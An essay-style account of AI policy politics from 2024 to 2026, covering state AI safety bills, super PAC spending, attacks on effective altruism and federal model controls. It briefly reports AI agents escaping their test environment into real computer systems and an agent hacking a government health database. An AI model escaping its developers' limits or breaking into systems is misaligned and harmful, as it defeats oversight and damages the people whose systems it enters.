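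Karlan accepts part of the objection. He agrees that good government matters enormously, and he would have spent more on helping poor countries collect taxes and regulate banks. But he says that knowing institutions matter does not tell an official which project will improve them. Welsh and Alzate (2026), in *To Meet Congress's Call for Results*, suggest that where trials are impossible, officials should write down their assumptions and compare the options anyway. Both work for organisations with a stake in the answer, the research firm Mathematica and GiveDirectly, but the advice is sensible, because an official who refuses to estimate still has to choose and will probably fund whatever the agency funded last year.

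The Center for Global Development's *Effective Altruists Should Be Working Here* makes a bolder case for policy work. Its main example is Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. The Gates Foundation gave Gavi about $4 billion between 2000 and 2020, and donor governments added $16.5 billion. Countries slightly too rich to qualify reached almost the same immunisation rates as those that just qualified, which the post attributes partly to the lower prices Gavi had negotiated. A sceptic could instead conclude that the poorer countries might have managed with less help, which shows how hard it is to measure the effect of even a policy that almost everybody considers a success.

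Congress has kept some of the focus on cost-effectiveness in foreign aid. Its spending law for 2026 provides $51.3 billion for international affairs, 66 per cent more than the administration requested. The law also requires the State Department to write a strategy for making aid more effective and sets aside $15 million for impact evaluations. Welsh and Alzate doubt that the department has enough people who know how to use the evaluations.

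## State AI laws and election spending, 2024 to 2026

Congress protected part of the foreign aid budget, but it passed no law to make advanced AI safer. Groups that wanted such a law turned to the states, especially California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. A state law can have national effect because a company is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for California. The companies and their investors opposed these efforts, and in 2026 both sides spent heavily on congressional elections.

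A federal law had looked most likely in 2023, when senators were discussing licences for the most powerful models. By spring 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were backing a lobbying campaign against strict rules, which they said would hand America's lead in AI to China. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now told Politico that he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which ended the federal reporting rule.

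### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, introduced the RAISE Act. All three bills targeted catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order. The table shows the version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed and the version of the RAISE Act that the governor agreed to sign.

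| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Those spending over $100 million to train a model above the threshold | All developers above the threshold, but most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; be able to shut the model down; hire outside auditors every year | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
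| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside backers | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | Encode and Secure AI Project, among others |
| Dropped along the way | A new state regulator; criminal penalties for false statements; lawsuits over negligence before any harm | Outside audits | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk; fines of $10 million and $30 million |
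| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

In California, an outside group that "sponsors" a bill proposes it and helps write it, so the backers' role in the wording is much easier to establish than RAND's role in Biden's order. The backers' ties to effective altruism vary. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site.) The chief executive of the Secure AI Project used to run FTX's Future Fund. But Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a teenager to fight the use of algorithms in criminal justice, and its funders include the Omidyar Network. Economic Security California Action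 belongs to a national group known mainly for promoting guaranteed incomes.

The most serious objection to SB 1047, raised by Meta and many academics, was that it might stop developers from releasing models that anyone can download. Developers cannot supervise the people who modify such models, but they feared being held liable for the results. Wiener narrowed the bill several times. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, still opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large models although small ones could be just as dangerous in high-risk settings.

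Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed much of their report by relying on disclosure. Wiener gave up the duty of care and the audits, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A company with $500 million in revenue risks a fine of only 0.2 per cent of that revenue per violation, so the law depends more on publicity and whistleblowers than on punishment. While legislators were considering the bill, OpenAI, which was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, subpoenaed Encode for information about its funding and its communications on SB 53. Encode denied that Musk was paying for its work.

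New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker final version. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that she was considering weakening the bill shortly after an industry group began advertising against Bores. The first ads cost only $118,350, and companies had been lobbying her for months, so the ads are unlikely to have been decisive. The final law is similar enough to SB 53 to weaken the companies' complaint that they face conflicting state rules.

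### Attempts to override the states

The complaint about differing state rules has some merit, since 50 definitions of a safety incident would help nobody. After Newsom signed SB 53, a software trade association said Congress should "advance a unified, national framework", according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. But the first federal attempts would have suspended state rules without replacing them.

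In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a shorter version but abandoned the deal within about a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was among the outraged conservatives who had contacted Blackburn's office. Safety groups had also campaigned against the moratorium, but they could not have won that vote without allies on the right who had no connection to effective altruism.

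A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argued that the order defied voters in Republican states as well as Democratic ones. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was promoting his own AI bill, which passed the state senate and then stalled.

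### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The table draws mainly on Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | August 2025 | A few months later, in response |
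| Aim | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Binding safety rules for frontier AI |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Chuck Schumer | Former members of Congress Brad Carson (Democrat) and Chris Stewart (Republican) |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna: $25 million each | Anthropic: $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit |
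| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Leading the Future and its affiliates told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. They spent much less on candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by all AI super PACs, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. By this count, supporters of regulation outspent their opponents by about 60 per cent, which does not fit the usual picture of a small safety movement facing unlimited industry money. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a total of $79 million from another tracker.

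Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. It gave to likely winners in both parties and spent heavily against a single prominent opponent. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, but most would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's advertised success rate of 92 per cent came from winning all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

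The advertisements rarely tried to persuade anyone about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

### The contest over Alex Bores

The prominent opponent was Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) puts total support from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. The attacks focused on Bores's former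 job at Palantir, a data company, rather than on the RAISE Act. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale donated to Leading the Future.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called this one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The victory was limited because Lasher promised much the same AI rules as Bores and told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had been the favourite, with support from Nadler, the retiring congressman, and $10 million from a group backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

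Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target politicians who wrote AI laws without the industry, and Public First wanted to show that it would defend them. A legislator watching the race could have drawn either lesson. Public First's supporters might have learned something from Carrick Flynn's defeat in Oregon four years earlier, although Bores was a much stronger candidate, with a record in office.

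### The November midterms

Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance specialists told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Leading the Future's main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

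The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is going to Congress from San Francisco. Its Republicans mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and focus more on who controls AI than on extinction. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice. Nine of the ten people were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that chose Republicans in close races at random would also have done very well.

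Observers disagree about whether AI itself changed how people voted. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Chow (2026) judged in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped the Democrats. Hashim (2026) thought in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had probably affected issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

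Hashim's first view seems closer to the truth for candidates. The exit poll combined two subjects and asked people to rate a factor the interviewer had named, which tends to produce high figures. When Blue Rose Research had voters rank 39 issues earlier in the year, AI came 29th, although it had risen faster than any other issue. The evidence on data centres is much stronger, because voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But objecting to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills does not mean endorsing the longtermist case for AI safety.

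The results may still lead to a safety law. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass something tougher than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI. He thinks the tougher law could require testing and approval of the most powerful models. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that her party should not wait until 2028. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

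### Humans First

The defeat of the moratorium had shown that many conservatives distrusted AI companies. The Center for AI Safety tried to organise these conservatives. In January 2026 two of its staff incorporated Humans First, a group with separate left and right wings, and the centre gave it a start-up loan. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who had helped arrange the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right wing, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left.

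Soon after Humans First launched, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, shared an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel calling the group a front for effective altruists. Sacks's post drew over 21 million views. The Center for AI Safety replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. In April, a month after its launch, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer and began moving its left wing into a separate group. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's *War Room* whose ideas had inspired the project, left because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan.

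Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Transformer concluded that the attacks over effective altruism had also contributed significantly to the split. The change did not satisfy the critics, some of whom now objected to Kremer's past instead.

People from the Center for AI Safety did set up the group, as Schachtel said. Humans First had still not repaid the loan by the summer, and Kremer has not disclosed its size. But Open Philanthropy's grants went to the centre, mostly years earlier, and Kremer says she had not heard of effective altruism until 2026. The industry also buys the appearance of popular support. Transformer reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to collect a list of 500,000 supporters.

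Humans First failed as a cross-party movement within weeks, but the conservative version has done better. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. The people *Transformer* spoke to at the group's New Jersey data centre protest that July knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

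### Whose interests the safety groups serve

Crozier (2026) charged in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that campaigners for AI safety are working for one company, an accusation the industry's supporters often repeat. The charge is strongest against Public First, because Anthropic is its main known funder and Dario Amodei gave its super PAC $1 million himself. Anthropic stipulated that its gift to the nonprofit could not pay for election work, but this is a weak safeguard because the gift frees the nonprofit's other money for campaigns. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* quotes Anthropic defending the donations on the grounds that "vast resources" have gone to groups on the other side.

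The state laws do little to make Anthropic's rivals pay for precautions it already takes or to keep new competitors out, which are two ways it could gain from regulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to Anthropic in full and exempt smaller companies from most duties, while OpenAI, Google and Meta can easily afford to comply. Anthropic probably gains more from its reputation as the responsible company, which public arguments about AI safety help to publicize.

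The charge fits the other groups less well. The sponsors of SB 1047 wanted a stricter bill than Anthropic did. Humans First has urged politicians to refuse money from the big AI companies, and its proposal to require approval before release would let the government block Anthropic's products. Kremer has responded to questions about her funding by saying she is "not for sale". The charge could become harder to answer, though. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's employees planned to give away billions of dollars, and that much of it could go to nonprofits aligned with effective altruism. Groups that depend on such gifts would have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, since its shares would have funded them.

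## The second Trump administration and effective altruism, 2025 and 2026

Officials in Donald Trump's second administration also accused AI safety groups of serving hidden interests, and in September 2026 several of them attacked effective altruism by name. That year the administration asked for early access to new AI models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two, and persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors. Some of these measures resemble proposals that researchers close to the movement had made years earlier.

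### Early 2025 and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump told his staff to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the office remained responsible for testing whether models posed dangers such as helping people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons.

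David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, led AI policy at the White House. The administration launched its AI plan on 23 July 2025 at a live event that *All-In* hosted with a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Sacks and his co-hosts went through the 28-page plan on stage, according to Fortune (2025). In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as an unlikely marriage of convenience that has proved durable.

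*America's AI Action Plan* treated regulation mainly as an obstacle, but it also called for research on understanding and controlling AI models and for government tests of the most capable ones. It would also require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. *Future Proof* had recommended compulsory screening to the British government in 2021, but Biden's order, which already contained a screening rule, was a closer precedent.

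Trump had not campaigned on AI. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reported in December 2025 that he had no ready-made political message about it, and that the White House was trying to present it as the space race of a new cold war with China. That framing made it easy to cast people who wanted AI companies to slow down as opponents.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

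In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that would suit it. The next month he attacked the "propaganda money" behind criticism of AI. Most of this money came from the effective altruism community, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks called the groups that received it the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that the rules they wanted could handicap American companies.

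He had a point about the money, since CSET, Horizon, RAND and the Center for AI Safety had all taken large sums from Open Philanthropy. But the groups do not all want the same policies. Fortune distinguished those that want heavy regulation or a pause in development from others, including Open Philanthropy. Propaganda is also a poor explanation for AI's unpopularity, since many voters who had never heard of effective altruism disliked data centres and feared for their jobs.

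### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first attack on effective altruism by a cabinet member came out of a contract dispute. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted fewer limits on its use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused, citing concerns about mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced a deal with the department instead. Forlini quotes Hegseth blaming effective altruism for "sanctimonious rhetoric" that he said Anthropic had used to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

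The movement's ideas explain little about this dispute. Civil liberties groups opposed mass surveillance long before effective altruism existed, and human rights organisations began the campaign against autonomous weapons. Hegseth's better argument, which did not depend on the movement, was that an elected government should decide how its army fights within the law. A supplier can reply that it is free to turn down a contract, and that the government can buy elsewhere, as it promptly did. The "supply chain risk" label went further than ending a contract, because Anthropic could also lose the business of other military suppliers.

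### The calls for slower development

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment and got into real computer systems. Two days later Congressman Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. Lieu had said in 2024 that he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down the automation of AI research.

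More warnings followed in September. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, credits the new interest in reform to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, again called for an industry-wide slowdown, third-party audits and international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also wanted slower development. They lead competing companies, and Altman and Musk had recently been fighting each other in court, so a shared loyalty to effective altruism is unlikely to explain their agreement.

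Wang (2026) nevertheless argues in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that the summer's events were part of a premeditated effort. The article, published in the conservative student newspaper *Stanford Review*, shows that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the employees' letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported the All-Party Group in London.

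Some of Wang's other links are weak. Wang includes Steven Adler, another of Guidelight's leaders, partly because he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. Wang also mentions that Longview Philanthropy took money from FTX's foundation, but Hedley became a director at Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX went bankrupt. Nobody has suggested that campaigners arranged for OpenAI's agents to escape. Groups that had warned of such an incident for years were bound to use it when it happened, and they could prepare to do so without a conspiracy.

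### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Trump responded on Monday 14 September. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, dismissing the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change. He told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy".

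The Defense Department's chief technology office then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 16 September Sacks, who had left his post but still advised Trump, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

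The Pentagon's slogan is easier to understand as a reply to the calls for a slowdown than as something posted "seemingly unprompted", as *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) describes it. Four of the best-known people in the industry had just asked for a slowdown, which the president opposed, and attacking a little-known philosophy was simpler than arguing with all of them.

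The attacks were organised to some extent. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as a campaign to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo against the movement was circulating in the White House the following week, written by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the government. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

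This exaggerates their part in a movement that neither claims to belong to. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early Anthropic employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". But the company has close personal ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy.

Paid influencers had been spreading similar messages for longer. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that over 80 influencers had probably been taking money for more than a year to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose the payments. One post that disclosed them named Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. Its findings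 concern industry groups, not the Pentagon or the White House.

### The administration's case and the replies

The administration's main argument is that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. This deserves to be taken seriously because the best open models are Chinese, and on cyber tasks open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If American companies alone stopped for a year, they could lose their whole lead. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) objects that once officials define American primacy as a matter of national security, they can call any slowdown dangerous.

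A stronger reply is that Amodei asked for international guardrails, which would also bind China if anyone could negotiate and verify them, which is far from certain. The administration has also weakened its case by letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Forlini mentions another motive, the fear that slower development would bring down a stock market that AI shares had pushed up.

The complaint about unelected donors is harder to dismiss. Dustin Moskovitz, who was not elected, has funded research, fellowships and advice that affected federal policy. Replying that the donations are legal and the recipients are independent does not fully answer the complaint. But it applies equally to the investors behind Leading the Future and to an outside adviser whose memo reaches the White House. A consistent critic would ask both sides to disclose their funding, including the sources of money paid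 to influencers.

"Hoax" is the wrong word for the danger because it implies that the people warning of it know it to be false. Many of them have held the same view for a decade, even though it did some harm to their careers. A sceptic could more modestly agree with the superforecasters, who thought extinction far less likely than Ord does. The July incident does not settle that disagreement, since breaking into a company is far less than destroying humanity. But it did show that AI systems could already escape the limits their developers had set, which is the kind of failure the movement had been paying people to study.

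The memo also objects on moral grounds that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". This caricatures a real disagreement. Much of effective altruists' giving goes abroad because they count everyone's wellbeing equally and a dollar usually does more good in a poor country. Some also worry about the welfare of shrimp. Someone who thinks a government owes more to its own citizens has good reason to reject these priorities as a guide to policy, but the case against an AI model that can attack a hospital's computers does not depend on those priorities.

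The movement's membership made it an easier target for a White House that regards Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, about 69 per cent were male and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. One official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic staff asked earlier in the year about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird".

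The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on the duty to help distant people inspired the movement's founders, replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He pointed to GiveWell, which has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also said that effective altruists had been right for years to warn that AI might not do what people wanted. The charity figures are good evidence against the claim that the movement is a cult with no interest in living people, though they have no bearing on whether its views on AI are correct.

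### Critics on the left and in AI safety

Few of Trump's opponents on the left defended the movement. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, argues that the movement has done far worse things than encourage gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis thinks Silicon Valley's elite adopted effective altruism to justify hoarding wealth. During the Pentagon dispute, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 urged readers not to glorify Anthropic, quoting Timnit Gebru's description of effective altruism as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy".

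Trump's officials describe effective altruism as a movement that wants to hold the AI industry back, while many left-wing writers describe it as the industry's own ideology. Both can cite examples, because people with ties to effective altruism have worked at the leading AI companies and have also campaigned to restrict them.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the more specific charge that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. One of its examples is Manifund, a funding body that recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, who was convicted over the FTX fraud. The charge is unfair to the movement's work on malaria and lead poisoning, but it fits AI policy better, where the same donors have often supported think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups alike.

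Some people who share effective altruists' fears about AI now want to keep their distance from the movement. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay on the same website, Dan Hendrycks claims that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs. Hendrycks makes this criticism even though Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety, which he directs.

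The worry about conflicts of interest is well founded, because Anthropic's employees may soon donate large sums to the movement's causes. It is much more doubtful that many effective altruists would accept human extinction in exchange for happy machines, since the main purpose of their work on AI has been to prevent extinction.

Conservative criticism continued after the midterms. Atwell (2026), in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, attacked the movement's ethics in early December.

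### Did the campaign change opinion?

The administration did not persuade most Americans that the danger was a hoax. In a late-September *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer mentions a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two-thirds were concerned about how fast AI was developing.

Forlini also says that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. One poll cannot show that, because it would take the same question asked before and after 14 September. With about 1,000 people in each poll, a change of less than 4 points could easily be chance. Even a larger rise might have come from the news rather than the campaign, such as CNN's report on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health database.

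Opinion of the movement itself is harder to measure because few people know what it is. Singer cites a finding in *The Economist* that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. These people are probably younger and better educated than average, and many may have heard of it from friends who belong. A breakdown by party would be the most useful evidence. Trump was unpopular in the autumn of 2026, so his attacks could have made Republicans more hostile to effective altruism and Democrats friendlier, with little effect on overall support.

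### Access, export controls and auditors

The administration took more control over the most capable AI models than Biden's had, while its officials mocked fears about AI. The table compares its three main measures with earlier proposals.

| Measure | Earlier proposal it resembles | Evidence of a connection | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order on access before release | Outside testing before release, in GovAI's research and at the British institute | Moderate: the American testing office began as the AI Safety Institute | The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos |
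| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Licences for the most powerful models, which senators discussed in 2023 | Very weak | Security fears; poor relations with Anthropic |
| September 2026 accord | Outside audits, in California's SB 1047 and Amodei's September appeal | Mainly timing | The summer's hacks; pressure from Congress |

The June order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that Jade Leung co-wrote, had recommended risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of models. The British institute put the idea into practice that year. In 2024 its American counterpart, where Paul Christiano led work on AI safety, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access. The American office survived under its new name, so Trump's officials inherited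 the method and some of the people who knew how to use it.

The letter Humans First sent Trump in May is another possible route. But Trump did not adopt its main demand, that the government approve models before release, since the June order disclaimed any power to license them. Mythos's hacking ability may have mattered more than either route, because any government that knew of it would have wanted to see the next model early.

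On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went well beyond a voluntary arrangement and imposed export controls on Anthropic, which then took down its Fable and Mythos models until 1 July. Export law restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and companies that sell models over the internet have customers worldwide. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) judged that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, reached a similar conclusion about the system as a whole.

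Effective altruist researchers had also proposed export controls, but on chips for China rather than on an American company's models. The licensing plans of 2023 would have given developers rules to follow. In early November 2026, however, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Companies and the public therefore could not easily tell what a model had to do to pass. Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were very slow, but in June the government moved against his company within days of a launch.

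Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September, 15 days after he called the danger a hoax. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The audits resemble those in SB 1047. Amodei had asked for outside audits two weeks before the accord and may have influenced it, but such audits are a familiar requirement in finance and an obvious request after a run of accidents.

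The accord could still turn out to be weak. The companies choose their own auditors and must hire them by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will have no agreed standard to apply for at least a month.

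## How much of the change the movement caused

Trump's accord and California's vetoed SB 1047 both rely on outside auditors, but a policy can resemble an earlier proposal without having been influenced by it. Academic studies of effective altruism mostly cover its members, funders and ideas. Claims about its effect on governments usually come from journalists, critics or the movement's own organisations.

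### Academic studies

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities, which were web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that its members will keep having a say in debates about AI because they have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. This helps to explain how a student who reads a forum might end up advising a minister. But the researchers set out to study how the community sustains itself, and they mention only as background, not as a finding, that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to it for solutions.

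*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) borrows a list of five conditions that help groups of experts influence policy: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; the subject is technical, with respected data, and the experts' aims fit the institution's; they get involved early, or at a stage that technical staff control; and they are credible and more united than their rivals. These conditions predict more success with technical rules that a few officials draft than with budgets that a legislature must pass, which is roughly what happened in Washington in 2021 and 2022. They would also predict success for company experts.

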